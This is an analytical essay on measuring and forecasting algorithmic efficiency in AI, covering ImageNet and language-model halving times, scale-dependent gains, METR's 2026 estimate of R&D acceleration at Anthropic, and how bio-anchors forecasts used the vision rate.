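Gundlach and colleagues imagine a series of identical mixture-of-experts transformers whose computation grows 4.1-fold a year. The series gains 63% a year in efficiency against an LSTM and nothing against a dense transformer. The growth rates in the table come from Gundlach and colleagues, but the starting gain of 100 in the first row is only an illustration.

| Year | Computation | Gain over an LSTM | Gain over a dense transformer |
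|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 100× | 2× |
| 2 | 4.1 | 163× | 2× |
| 3 | 17 | 266× | 2× |
| 4 | 69 | 433× | 2× |
| 5 | 283 | 706× | 2× |

Both columns are correct. The LSTM column shows how much computation the developer saves by not using a 2012 method, and the other column shows that nobody has found a better method in the meantime.

The formula behind the table comes from setting the loss of a new method equal to the loss of the reference algorithm and solving for the computation that the reference algorithm would need. If α_new and α_ref are the exponents of their power laws, the gain for a model trained with C FLOP is

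gain(C) = k × C^(α_new / α_ref − 1)

where k is a constant. The power here is the δ of the general formula for a scale-dependent gain, so it is zero when the two exponents are equal.

With the fitted exponents of 0.093 and 0.067, the power is 0.39 and the yearly growth is 4.1^0.39, or 73%, compared with the reported 63%. An LSTM exponent of 0.069 instead of 0.067 would give 63%, so a change of 0.002 in one fitted exponent can move the apparent rate of progress by ten percentage points.

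The choice of baseline affects some kinds of measurement much more than others. Davidson argues that AI companies probably measure their progress every few months, against methods they were using recently. Suppose a company adopts a method that gives a twofold gain at its current scale, and the method's lead over its predecessor then grows by 63% a year. Measured against the predecessor, the gain is 3.3-fold after one year and 5.3-fold after two. But if the company updates its baseline when it adopts the method, it records the twofold gain once and leaves out the later growth. Davidson concludes that scale dependence probably inflates internal estimates only slightly. This conclusion depends on a guess about company practice, and Davidson asks the companies to publish the data.

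Studies that fit a single formula to a decade of published models are more likely to count the growing advantage of an old invention as a stream of new ones, because training budgets rose throughout the period. Hernandez and Brown avoided this problem by fixing the target at AlexNet's accuracy. The growth of training budgets after 2012 could not raise their 44-fold figure, because later networks had to reach the same target with less computation, which required better methods. But a fixed target can't show whether those methods save more at the accuracy people want today.

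### Image classification is in the small range

The record-setting ImageNet runs used roughly 10^16 to 3 × 10^17 FLOP, about the same scale as the language experiments by Gundlach and colleagues. Their largest transformer needed about 2 × 10^17 FLOP, by the usual rule of six FLOP per parameter per token.

At the small end of that range, progress in language was modest. The tested changes together gave a measured 7.9-fold gain. Gundlach and colleagues add rough figures from other papers for mixture-of-experts, better data and better ways of splitting text into tokens, and get a total of at most 76-fold. A 76-fold gain over the 11 years from 2012 to 2023 means that the compute needed for the same performance halved every 21 months. That is slower than the 16 months for vision, even though the language figure includes gains from data.

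The 44-fold figure may be a small-scale result, and the gain for larger image classifiers may have been bigger. This is an untested inference from language to vision, but ImageNet results weakly support it. The halving time was slightly shorter at ResNet-50's accuracy than at AlexNet's, and the fitted formula also gives somewhat faster progress at higher accuracies.

However, FLOP counts may be a poor way to compare scale across fields. In 2012, a run of about 10^17 FLOP produced the world's best image classifier, and the designers of the later networks developed their ideas on runs not much bigger. Language models trained with so little computation barely work, and the transformer's inventors were using 10 to 100 times as much. If a technique shows its full benefit at around the scale it was designed for, the ImageNet runs were large enough to show it and the small language runs were not.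 The vision gain might then hardly grow with scale.

### Small experiments and long extrapolations

Gundlach and colleagues ran their final experiments in three days on eight graphics chips, and a 2023 budget of 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP is tens of thousands of times larger than their largest runs. Over that distance, small errors in the exponents become large errors in the result. They tested this by making the gap between the transformer's exponent and the LSTM's 25% wider or narrower while keeping the loss at 10^16 FLOP at its measured value. The 3,360-fold gain then ranged from 485-fold, which means the compute needed halved every 15 months, to 35,860-fold, which means it halved every nine. The estimate by Ho and colleagues falls inside that range, so the experiments can't show that it is too high. A harsher test, which also let the predicted losses at small scales change, gave a range of 17-fold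 to 2.16 million-fold. The two scale-dependent changes still accounted for most of the gain in every version.

The quality of the LSTM baseline is a more serious problem. The transformer's exponent of 0.093 falls within the range of 0.092 to 0.106 that other researchers found in a careful replication. Gundlach and colleagues found very little published work on how LSTMs scale, so there is no comparable check on the LSTM's exponent of 0.067.

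One of the paper's tests shows how much the settings matter. A small LSTM reached a loss of 6.5 with the recommended amount of dropout (randomly switching off parts of the network during training) and 5.9 without it. On the paper's fitted LSTM curve, closing that gap with computation alone would take about eight times as much, which equals the modern transformer's entire measured lead at the easiest threshold. The paper's baseline uses the better setting, but other improvements of this size may remain undiscovered, especially for large LSTMs. If so, the transformer's advantage at 2023 budgets could be much smaller than 1,300-fold.

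The reconstruction also combines scaling laws with different exponents. Gundlach and colleagues take the advantage of transformers over LSTMs from their own curves (exponent about 0.09) and the value of the sizing correction from DeepMind's law (about 0.15). They also don't know which sizing advice each developer followed. These problems affect the 3.7-fold factor much more than the larger claim about transformers.

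Earlier studies disagree about exponents. Several that Gundlach and colleagues cite found that changing a network's design or optimiser made little difference to the exponent, but one study of speech recognition found that transformers scaled better than LSTMs. The speech result is the closest thing to independent confirmation, and it comes from a field other than text.

Some evidence suggests that Gundlach and colleagues understate scale dependence. They treat mixture-of-experts as a constant twofold gain, but Forethought points to two later studies in which the gain grows with computation. The gain is 7-fold at 10^22 FLOP in one study and 20-fold at 10^20 FLOP in the other. These estimates differ, but if either is roughly right, the zero in the example of the two baselines is wrong. With Davidson's invented numbers for mixture-of-experts, the gain over a dense transformer would grow by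 about 17% a year at historical rates of spending.

Other evidence suggests that progress at a fixed, modest target has been quite fast. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) estimate that the training time needed to match GPT-2's loss fell 700-fold between 2019 and 2026, halving about every nine months. Growing budgets can't explain this because the target stayed the same. Because the figure measures time, it may include faster software that leaves the FLOP count unchanged, and part of it probably reflects how inefficient the original GPT-2 run was. Even so, it is hard to reconcile with the 1.33-fold gain from the four changes that Gundlach and colleagues reverted. They tested a short list of well-known techniques, and the many small tricks they left out may add up to a large gain.

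### Frontier models trained with less computation than outsiders assumed

Anthropic's figures for 2026 are evidence against the view that progress depends mostly on growing training budgets. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), the company's chief science officer, writes that algorithmic progress has dominated recent gains in capability. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 took under 10^26 FLOP to train, including some that advanced the frontier, and outside estimates had generally been too high. If the runs were smaller than people thought, methods must account for a larger share of the improvement.

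Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who also worked on the 2020 paper, made the same disclosure that day. The Chinese technology site IT之家 (2026) reports that he credits much of the recent improvement to better algorithms but still calls computation an important foundation for AI research. He also believes Anthropic trains more efficiently than its competitors, so the company's figures may not be typical of the industry.

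Kaplan's data also show that capability can rise a great deal while pre-training loss, the quantity in nearly all the scaling experiments, stays the same. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, gives the figures for OpenAI's models, with capability measured on Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks:

| Model | Pre-training loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
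| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

The first three models predict text almost equally well, and the 22-point difference between GPT-4o and o3 comes mainly from large-scale reinforcement learning. GPT-4.5 has the lowest loss but scores below both reasoning models. Claude Sonnet 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 also have nearly identical losses, but their scores rise from 130 to 133 to 140. A study that measured efficiency by loss alone would have found almost no progress in either series.

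These figures are strong evidence against the idea that larger training runs caused most of the recent progress, but much weaker evidence against scale dependence. A run somewhat below 10^26 FLOP is still thousands of times larger than the 2023 compute budget that Gundlach and colleagues used, and its methods may work only at that size. Similarly, a developer can use far less compute than its rivals and still depend on scale. DeepSeek-V3's final training run took 2.8 million chip-hours, against 30.8 million on more powerful chips for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, but Josephson notes that the innovations that helped DeepSeek most work best in large models.

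No one knows whether reinforcement learning becomes more valuable with scale. Forethought thinks it probably does, because a model learns from its successes and a weak model has few successes worth learning from. Small models also seem to stop improving much earlier than large ones. But nobody has published a curve showing how the compute-equivalent gain from reinforcement learning changes with the amount of training computation. Such a curve would be hard to produce because the gain also depends on the data and on every earlier stage of training. The main benefit may also be better performance on unfamiliar tasks, for which there is no agreed measure.

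## Whether a past rate can be projected into the future

Hernandez and Brown measured seven years of progress but did not forecast future gains, because they considered credible forecasting "a substantial enterprise" and preferred not to do it rather than do it badly. They did say that if researchers started to find only incremental gains, such as a doubling of efficiency every five years, most people would understand that algorithmic progress had slowed. Doubling every five years is a gain of 15% a year, compared with 68% when efficiency doubles every 16 months. Over ten years, efficiency would increase 4-fold instead of 181-fold.

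The difference between the two rates would take a while to notice. After one year the gains would differ by a factor of about 1.5, which is less than the effect of changing the learning-rate schedule in the original study. After three years the gains would be 4.8-fold and 1.5-fold, and the difference would be easy to see.

### The case for a steady rate

Some algorithmic trends have lasted for decades. Bixby found that mixed-integer solvers doubled in speed every 13 months for 21 years, a trend Hernandez and Brown call surprisingly consistent. They attribute part of the smoothness to the benchmark, which pools many problems of varying difficulty. As some problems become easy, others become solvable, so the total keeps improving. AlexNet's accuracy is a single target, with no harder problems to keep the trend going. The solver record is therefore stronger evidence for steady progress across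 a field whose goals keep changing than for steady progress on one old benchmark.

Hernandez and Brown also point out that chips had been through only six doublings when Moore described his trend in 1965, yet naively extrapolating it predicted personal computers and smartphones. The ImageNet record covers about five and a half doublings, nearly as many as Moore had.

Moore's law is a biased comparison because people remember it for having lasted, while exponential trends that stop after six doublings usually go unnamed. Progress in linear programming continued much longer, for more than 15 doublings on one production-planning model, and then nearly stopped. A forecaster who projected that trend forward in 2003 would have been wrong, despite having far better evidence for it than Moore had for his.

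The six ImageNet records allow a small test of extrapolation. Suppose a forecaster had drawn a straight line on a logarithmic scale from AlexNet to the latest record at the time, then extended it to May 2019, when EfficientNet reached a 44-fold gain.

| Latest record at the time | Halving time so far | Predicted gain by May 2019 | Actual gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| GoogLeNet, September 2014 | 13 months | 89× | 44× |
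| MobileNet v1, April 2017 | 17 months | 31× | 44× |
| ShuffleNet v1, July 2017 | 14 months | 63× | 44× |
| ShuffleNet v2, June 2018 | 15.5 months | 41× | 44× |

The predictions are off by a factor of two at most, which is respectable for a forecast nearly five years ahead. But nobody could have made them at the time, because the figures come from retraining the networks in 2020. The test also shows only that the rate was fairly stable while investment in AI kept rising.

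### Earlier changes of pace

In language models, Ho and colleagues found only one marked change of pace, a speed-up from the start of 2017. Their estimate of the earlier rate rests on few models, so the change may be partly noise. The transformer also appeared in 2017. If it caused the speed-up, the eight-month halving time averages one big jump with many smaller gains, and projecting it forward assumes that another invention of that size will come soon enough to sustain the rate.

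Their study also contains slight evidence of a slowdown. For pairs of models, Ho and colleagues separated the improvement due to algorithms from that due to more computation and data. Algorithms account for 41% of the improvement from a simple recurrent network (2012) to an LSTM (2016), but only 5% of the improvement from a transformer (2018) to GPT-2 (2019).

Ho and colleagues think the share fell mainly because spending on computation grew so fast. They considered two other explanations, that the transformer was a one-time breakthrough and that innovation is in long-term decline, but found them less convincing because progress did not slow after the start of 2018 and, if anything, sped up slightly. Their explanation seems right, although their test is too weak to rule out a moderate slowdown. As in the vision study, the falling share is not evidence of a slowdown, because the formula assumes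 a constant rate of progress.

### Why ideas may get harder to find

The standard argument for a slowdown comes from the economics of research. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2017), which Hernandez and Brown quote, Bloom and three other economists treat growth as the number of researchers multiplied by the productivity of each. They found that transistor density kept doubling on schedule, as Moore's law predicts, but that this took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. They found the same pattern in a broad range of other cases.

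Cunningham and colleagues apply a 1995 equation by the economist Charles Jones to AI:

Ȧ = L^λ × A^(1−β)

Here A is algorithmic efficiency, Ȧ is the amount it rises in a year, and L is research input, such as the number of researchers. The exponent λ measures how much extra research adds at any one time. It is 1 if twice as many researchers make twice as much progress, and lower if they duplicate each other's work. The exponent β measures how quickly improvements get harder to find as efficiency rises. If β is zero, past progress doesn't make the next percentage gain harder.

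Dividing both sides by A gives the percentage growth rate:

growth of A = L^λ / A^β

If β is above zero, every gain in efficiency raises the denominator and slows further growth. The rate stays constant only if L^λ rises as fast as A^β, which is the steady state:

growth of A = (λ/β) × growth of L

In the steady state, the growth rate of efficiency is proportional to the growth rate of research input. Cunningham and colleagues report that β is well above zero in industries from agriculture to semiconductors. Studies of software and AI also find that efficiency gains don't sustain their own growth rate unless they feed back into research in some other way.

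Tadepalli collected values of λ/β, the return on research, for several fields, and the central figures for vision were 1.2 to 1.3. At 1.25, doubling efficiency every 16 months (0.75 doublings a year) requires research input to grow by 0.75/1.25 = 0.6 doublings a year, or one every 20 months. After ten years, research input would have to be 64 times as large. The table shows how much progress the next ten years would bring if research grows more slowly from now on. It assumes that λ is 1 and that research has grown at the steady-state rate until now.

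| Research input from now on | Efficiency gain over ten years | Halving time at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Doubles every 20 months | 181× | 16 months |
| Doubles every five years | 18× | 40 months |
| Stops growing | 8× | 83 months |

In the last row, the number of researchers stops growing but does not fall, and this alone causes the slowdown. The halving time passes five years, which is Hernandez and Brown's warning sign, after about six and a half years.

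Whether the past rate lasts depends more on research budgets than on the exact return on research. One of Tadepalli's vision estimates of that return has an interval from 0.7 to 2.1. If research stopped growing, those two values would give ten-year gains of about 4-fold and 14-fold, both far below the 181-fold gain at the past rate.

The same arithmetic weakens the analogy with Moore's law. Transistor density doubled about 22 times while the number of researchers doubled a little over four times, so each doubling of researchers yielded about five doublings of density. Sustaining that trend took one doubling of research about every 11 years, whereas the vision trend would need one every 20 months. The two studies don't measure research input in the same way, but the gap is large. If the figures are roughly right, algorithmic progress in vision depends much more on rapid growth in research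 than Moore's law did.

### Chips for experiments, and benchmarks that run out

Cunningham and colleagues list inputs other than researchers that could hold back progress even if the number of researchers, or of AI systems doing research, keeps rising. One is chips, which are needed to test ideas. If good ideas and experiments are hard to substitute for each other, more ideas with the same number of chips add little.

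This could matter more as training runs grow, because the benefit of some methods appears only at large scale. Suppose a laboratory's number of chips triples every year while its largest training run grows fourfold, and a convincing test must use 1% of the computation of the largest run. The number of tests the laboratory can run then falls by a quarter every year. Cunningham and colleagues note that algorithmic progress has historically accompanied growth in computation, and that power supplies, capital or the size of the economy may limit that growth.

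They also list high-quality data as a possible limit. Ho and colleagues found that most gains came from better use of each token, which suggests that data won't run short soon, but this finding comes from the least reliable part of their fit.

A trend can also end because its benchmark becomes too easy. Hernandez and Brown observe that researchers have been solving benchmarks faster and faster. AI took 15 years to reach human level on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, seven years on ImageNet, and nine months on GLUE, a set of language tests. Once models score close to the maximum, better methods can hardly raise the score, and researchers move on. Efficiency at reaching an old target may still be improving, but few people have a reason to measure it.

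The problem now affects measures of general capability too. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) write in the full title of their METR update on public models, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". Progress looks slower than it is when models are near the maximum score on a benchmark, so an apparent slowdown in the coming years could be real or could be caused by the tests.

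### The speed-up after 2024

Several measures of capability have risen faster in recent years. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, has grown 90% faster since April 2024 than in the two years before. Growth in the time horizon that METR measures sped up by 40% in October 2024.

In April 2026, Epoch AI tested whether such changes are more than noise. It used the capabilities index, the logarithm of the time horizon, an index of mathematics benchmarks and an index of results on WeirdML, a coding test. It fitted eight curves to each of the four, from a straight line to a hyperbola that reaches infinity at a finite date. To judge how well each curve forecast, the researchers fitted it to the early data, checked its predictions for the next six months, added one more observation and repeated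 the process.

On three of the measures, fitting one straight line to reasoning models and another to the rest gave the best forecasts. Reasoning models started from a higher level and improved two to three times as fast. Several other accelerating curves did nearly as well on each measure, so Epoch AI can't give a precise growth rate. WeirdML showed no acceleration, perhaps because it allows a model only five attempts and no outside tools, and recent training has not focused on working within those limits. It also has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so a change would be hard to detect.

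The best fit is two straight lines, which describe a field that sped up once and then progressed steadily. That is a reason to stop projecting the old rate, but not to expect the new one to keep rising. The three measures that accelerated concentrate on programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers and reinforcement learning works best. Epoch AI warns that progress on other tasks may not have sped up as much.

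*METR Time Horizons*, an essay from early 2026, argues that the speed-up of 2024 and 2025 made AI less dependent on computation than people had believed, because companies had found ways to improve models with a fraction of their total training computation. The essay's best guess was nevertheless a slowdown in 2026 and 2027. So far, the evidence from 2026 points against a slowdown.

### METR's investigation of Anthropic

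The most detailed evidence of acceleration is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises METR's method. METR staff, equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, worked inside the company from 12 August to 29 October. They interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on benchmark scores, training computation, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

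METR's main measure is Anthropic's version of the Epoch index. Since October 2025, scores on it have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR compares the present pace with that of March 2024 to October 2025 and concludes that Anthropic is probably improving its models about twice as fast on well-specified tasks, though METR would not be surprised if the figure were 1.3 or 3. According to the German text of the report in uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, METR had thought such a speed-up unlikely because, with diminishing returns and a dependence on growing computation, it would take a remarkable increase in other inputs.

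METR is confident that faster growth in training computation did not cause the change. It guesses that AI systems doing research account for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, although other causes probably played a large part in late 2025. AI has become a large and fast-growing part of L in the research equation.

The estimated acceleration ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times across the alternative analyses METR tried, and it is only 1.4 times when models from all developers are included. METR suggests this figure may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores understated its progress or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models.

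The estimated rate also depends on when the faster period is taken to begin. *Over eight months of progress in two* describes an earlier estimate that Anthropic made when it released its Mythos Preview model. Growth had risen 1.86-fold, from 15.5 to 28.8 index points a year, if the faster period began with Claude Opus 4.5, but 4.28-fold, from 15.7 to 67.4 points a year, if it began one model later. Two or three recent scores can evidently change such an estimate a lot.

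Some of the scores come from models that the public can't use. The Indian Express reports in *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* that the systems behind the acceleration include three that finished training between July and October 2026. The blogger thezvi notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that adding recent internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9, and that the public models alone could be read as an unchanged trend with one jump.

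METR also lists reasons its estimate of the acceleration could be too high or too low. It may be too high because the index favours tasks with checkable answers, or because Anthropic's progress between 2023 and 2025 was unusually slow. It may be too low because some growth rates have risen further in recent months and AI is taking over more of the research. Chan and Huamani report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR's team did not fully agree.

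Outsiders can't settle these questions, because Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information and removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish accepts that this makes METR's work harder to check. His statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) says that revealing what drives the speed-up would be commercially sensitive and would risk "handing out a roadmap for others to go faster". METR was free to publish its overall conclusions and to say that they depended on redacted material.

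Employees who use the most capable internal model told METR that they are about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. If that were true of all research input and λ were 1, efficiency would grow about 12 times as fast, but overall progress has sped up only about twofold. The employees may be overestimating, AI may be helping least with the most important steps, or experiments may be limiting what the extra work can achieve. METR saw no sign of a serious limit from algorithms, data or computation in the next 12 months, but its view of the bottlenecks changed several times during the investigation.

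The speed-up might also feed itself once AI does research, because better algorithms make better AI, which finds better algorithms. Cunningham and colleagues calculate that this loop would sustain an acceleration, with no growth in staff or chips, if each extra point on the Epoch index raised research productivity by at least 15%. From engineers' reports, they estimate that the actual figure has been about 9% since coding agents appeared. By that estimate, the speed-up would fade if staff and chips stopped growing. They published this calculation seven weeks before METR's report, describe it as back-of-the-envelope and say that the 9% figure has been rising.

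### Why faster capability growth is not an efficiency rate

A forecaster can't simply divide a halving time of 16 or 8 months by 1.9, because METR's figure measures how fast the best score rises, while a halving time measures how fast the compute needed to reach a score already achieved falls.

The capability formula in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* shows how projecting a past rate can go wrong. In it, algorithms and data add 0.3 points a year, and computation growing 4.1-fold a year adds 0.24, for a total of 0.54. If total growth became 1.9 times as fast while computation kept growing at the same rate, the total would be 1.02 points a year, and algorithms and data would have to contribute 0.78 of that. Their contribution would rise 2.6-fold, more than the total.

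Converting to FLOP raises the yearly efficiency gain from 6-fold to 106-fold. Using the two ends of METR's interval, 1.5 and 2.8, gives 29-fold and about 1,900-fold. These converted figures are not suitable for a forecast.

The conversion fails because the formula's weight for computation comes from older model families that differed mainly in the scale of their pre-training. Newer models get part of their scores from reinforcement learning and extra computation at run time. Part of the rise in the index may also reflect training aimed at the kinds of tasks it contains. METR's finding is no less important for anyone worried about how capable AI will be next year, but it can't give a halving time for training computation.

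METR saw much more direct evidence about the halving time. According to thezvi, Anthropic gave METR historical data on algorithmic efficiency in pre-training and reinforcement learning, and on how efficiently the company uses its data. Bot Mutiny lists estimates of algorithmic progress among the evidence that METR could not describe publicly. So at least one laboratory has measured whether its efficiency gains are speeding up, but the results are not public.

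### The forecast for 2026

The vision rate itself makes a prediction that is now due. EfficientNet set the last ImageNet record in May 2019. With a halving every 16 months, the computation needed to reach AlexNet's accuracy should have fallen by a further factor of

2^(84/16) = 38

by May 2026, for a total gain of nearly 1,700-fold since 2012. With Erdil and Besiroglu's nine months, the further gain would be about 645-fold.

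The 16-month prediction is a drop from 6.0 × 10^15 FLOP to about 1.6 × 10^14, roughly a tenth of what EfficientNet-b0 uses in a single pass through the photographs. A network could reach that total with two passes at about 20 million operations per image. EfficientNet-b0 needed four passes at 390 million. ShuffleNet, the record-setter with the fewest operations per image, used 140 million and 20 or more passes. The nine-month rate would leave enough for one pass at about 2.4 million operations per image.

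OpenAI's list of records has no vision entry after EfficientNet, so it can't show whether either prediction came true. Erdil and Besiroglu's data include some later networks, but they fitted a single constant rate to the whole period. A proper check would count the FLOP that a current method needs to reach 79.1% top-5 accuracy when trained on the same photographs. Records for the shortest training time also reflect faster code and better chips. Records on CIFAR, a collection of much smaller pictures, use a different target, so they can't simply extend the ImageNet series.

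Data from language models can partly substitute over nearly the same seven years. Cunningham and colleagues report that the time needed to train a model to GPT-2's loss fell 700-fold. The cost of matching the largest GPT-2 fell about 50-fold, after a rough allowance for cheaper hardware. Both figures exceed the 38-fold gain expected from the vision rate, although the first includes faster software and the second includes better training data. If efficiency had doubled only every five years, the slowdown Hernandez and Brown warned of, the gain would have been 2.6-fold. In language, at least, that slowdown had not happened by 2026.

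On AlexNet's target, however, the trend has to end. If the training compute required kept halving every 16 months for ten more years, it would fall to about 9 × 10^11 FLOP by 2036. Spread over one pass through ImageNet, that is about 230,000 operations per picture, while a colour picture at the usual resolution of 224 by 224 pixels contains about 150,000 numbers. A future method could train on fewer or smaller pictures, but compute could not fall much further. A forecast that the rate will last until 2036 therefore assumes that it will carry over to harder targets.

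## What forecasting models did with the vision rate

Forecasts of when AI will reach some level of ability often compare the training computation such a system would need with the computation developers can afford. These forecasts treat algorithmic progress as a yearly multiplier on the computation developers can afford. In 2020, few measurements of this multiplier from modern machine learning existed besides the ImageNet result, so several influential models used it.

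### The 7.5 million-fold estimate

Hernandez and Brown were the first to use the vision rate they had measured. They multiplied a 25-fold gain in efficiency by a 300,000-fold growth in the computation used for the largest training runs, for a combined increase of 7.5 million-fold. They used 25 rather than 44 because the computation data end in 2018, a year before EfficientNet. On a logarithmic scale, efficiency accounts for only a fifth of the combined increase.

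The two factors come from different systems, so Hernandez and Brown had to say which systems their product applies to. They chose "capabilities of interest", meaning whatever developers were training at close to the largest scale of 2018. The 300,000-fold growth in compute applies to those systems by definition, so the only open question is whether the 25-fold efficiency gain is right for them.

They think the product, 7.5 million, is probably too low, because translation, Go and Dota had improved faster than vision and because their method leaves out the gains made when a capability is first reached. They suggest that the first systems to reach a capability, such as AlexNet, Seq2Seq and the original AlphaGo, might add a factor of 100 or more. A factor of 100 would raise the product to 750 million. They expect this omission to outweigh any error from vision not being typical.

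The computation factor is at least as doubtful. Hadshar (2023), in *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*, notes that OpenAI's 2018 analysis found that the computation used in the largest runs doubled every 3.6 months, while later work with more data found a doubling time of about six months. Over five and a half years, computation would grow roughly 300,000-fold at the faster rate and about 2,000-fold at the slower one. With the slower rate, the product would be about 50,000. The 7.5 million figure is best read as describing a few exceptional runs.

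Based on the vision rate, Hernandez and Brown recommended raising expectations of progress modestly for the short term, and potentially by a lot for the long term if efficiency kept improving at a similar rate.

### Cotra's discount

In her 2020 report, Cotra estimated how much computation it would take to train a transformative model with 2020 methods, then lowered that requirement for each later year. Epoch AI's summary of the report describes her six hypotheses about the requirement, most of them based on the human brain. The lifetime hypothesis counts the computation a brain performs from birth to age 32, and the evolution hypothesis counts all the computation in nervous systems since the first neurons. Three neural-network hypotheses assume a model with the brain's processing power and differ in how much experience it needs before it can tell whether a change has helped. The genome hypothesis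 assumes the model has as many parameters as the human genome has bytes.

Each hypothesis has its own halving time and ceiling on future gains. The last column shows how long efficiency would take to reach the ceiling at that halving time.

| Hypothesis | Weight | Halving time | Ceiling on gains after 2020 | Years to reach it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 5% | 3.5 years | 100× | 23 |
| Neural network, short horizon | 15% | 3 years | 100× | 20 |
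| Genome | 10% | 3 years | 1,000× | 30 |
| Neural network, medium horizon | 30% | 2 years | 1,000× | 20 |
| Neural network, long horizon | 20% | 2 years | 10,000× | 27 |
| Evolution | 10% | 2 years | 100,000× | 33 |

The remaining 10% covers the possibility that every hypothesis is far too low. Cotra reasoned that if a transformative model already needs little computation, there is less room to reduce it, so the hypotheses that require less computation have slower rates of progress and lower limits on total progress. The weighted average halving time is about 2.4 years, up from her starting point of 16 months. Her discount for having to improve a transformative model through proxies cut the rate of progress nearly in half.

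The ceilings look low now. At the 3-fold yearly gain that Epoch AI later measured for language models, efficiency would have risen more than 700-fold between 2020 and 2026. That is well past the two lowest ceilings and close to the next two, which Cotra's rates would not reach until 2040 or later. Cotra could reply that reducing the compute needed to train today's language models is not the same as reducing the compute needed to train a transformative one.

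*What Happened With Bio Anchors?* compares the yearly growth in effective compute that Cotra and later Davidson expected, 3.6-fold, with Epoch AI's estimate of 10.7-fold. The forecast assumed algorithmic progress of 30% a year, while Epoch AI estimated 200%. On a logarithmic scale, this difference accounts for about three-quarters of the forecast's shortfall.

The discount accounts for about a third of the gap between 30% and 200% a year, again in logarithms. Without it, Cotra would have used the 16-month rate, which is 68% a year. The rest of the mistake comes from the vision measurement being slower than the language one. The essay's explanation is that AlexNet's accuracy was an easy target and that measured progress varies tenfold between easy and hard targets. But most of that variation comes from a single extrapolated row in Erdil and Besiroglu's table, so a difference in method or in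 what counts as progress is at least as likely an explanation.

In 2022, Cotra moved her median date for transformative AI from 2050 to 2040. She did not give a new halving time for algorithms, but she said a better model would tie algorithmic progress to research spending. Her most important reason for the change was that she had lowered her threshold and now thought automating most AI research would be transformative enough. The last of her reasons was an almost tenfold increase in her estimate of how much computation a dollar bought in 2020.

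### A test in which the rate hardly mattered

Hadshar's study seems to contradict the idea that this one parameter made the forecast wrong. It uses the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which superforecasters (people with a strong record in earlier forecasting contests) predicted how far training efficiency on ImageNet would improve by 2024 and 2030. Their median answers imply that the compute needed for training halves every 1.6 years (about 19 months), slower than the historical 16 months but faster than any of Cotra's rates. Some expected nobody to keep working on the problem. Others pointed out that newer networks on a public leaderboard already achieved good accuracy with far fewer operations than EfficientNet.

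With the superforecasters' inputs, Cotra's model gives a median date of about 2090, mostly because the superforecasters expected spending to grow slowly and chip prices to fall slowly. Hadshar then lengthened the 1.6 years to 2.7 to imitate Cotra's discount, and the results barely changed.

The ceilings probably explain why. At 1.6 years per halving, efficiency reaches a 1,000-fold ceiling in 16 years, and at 2.7 years it takes 27. Even the 100,000-fold ceiling takes only 45 years at the slower rate. If computation becomes affordable around 2090, efficiency has already reached its ceiling at either rate. The test shows that the rate does not matter in a slow forecast with low ceilings. It provides little evidence about a forecast in which the important dates are five or ten years away.

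### The domain transfer multiplier

Epoch AI's 2023 interactive model keeps Cotra's general approach but makes the discount a separate parameter. It multiplies Erdil and Besiroglu's vision rate, 0.4 orders of magnitude a year, by a "domain transfer multiplier" for how much faster or slower efficiency improves in potentially transformative systems than in vision.

Epoch AI fitted its staff's guesses with a lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the multiplier follows a bell curve. The logarithm has a mean of −0.410 and a standard deviation of 0.488, so the median multiplier is

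e^(−0.410) = 0.66

The middle 80% of the distribution runs from about 0.35 to 1.24, with roughly a one in five chance that progress is faster than in vision. The median rate is 0.27 orders of magnitude a year, compared with 0.4 in vision, so the halving time is about 14 months instead of nine.

Epoch AI's discount is close to the mildest of Cotra's, since lengthening the halving time from 16 months to two years also multiplies the rate by about two-thirds. The two models' final rates still differ widely because they start from different measurements of the same benchmark. Epoch AI's discounted rate is faster than Cotra's undiscounted one.

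The multiplier delays the forecast more when computation grows more slowly. Suppose a system needs 10,000 times the effective compute of today's largest run. If actual computation grows 4.1-fold a year, the median multiplier lengthens the wait from 3.9 years to 4.6. If computation stopped growing, the multiplier would lengthen the wait from 10 years to 15.

The model's ceiling on algorithmic gains is higher than Cotra's. The median ceiling is about 5.2 orders of magnitude above the 2023 level, and the middle 80% of the distribution runs from about 2 to 12. Efficiency grows exponentially until it nears the ceiling, then flattens. It nears the ceiling after about 20 years at the discounted rate and after 13 at the undiscounted rate.

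Under its default settings, the model gave a 57% chance of transformative AI by 2030 and 85% by 2050. Epoch AI presented these figures as the output of an extrapolation, not as its authors' overall view. There is some doubt about which base rate produced them, because the technical appendix still lists 0.55, the midpoint of an earlier staff poll, while the main text gives 0.4. With 0.55, the discounted halving time is about 10 months, close to the vision rate.

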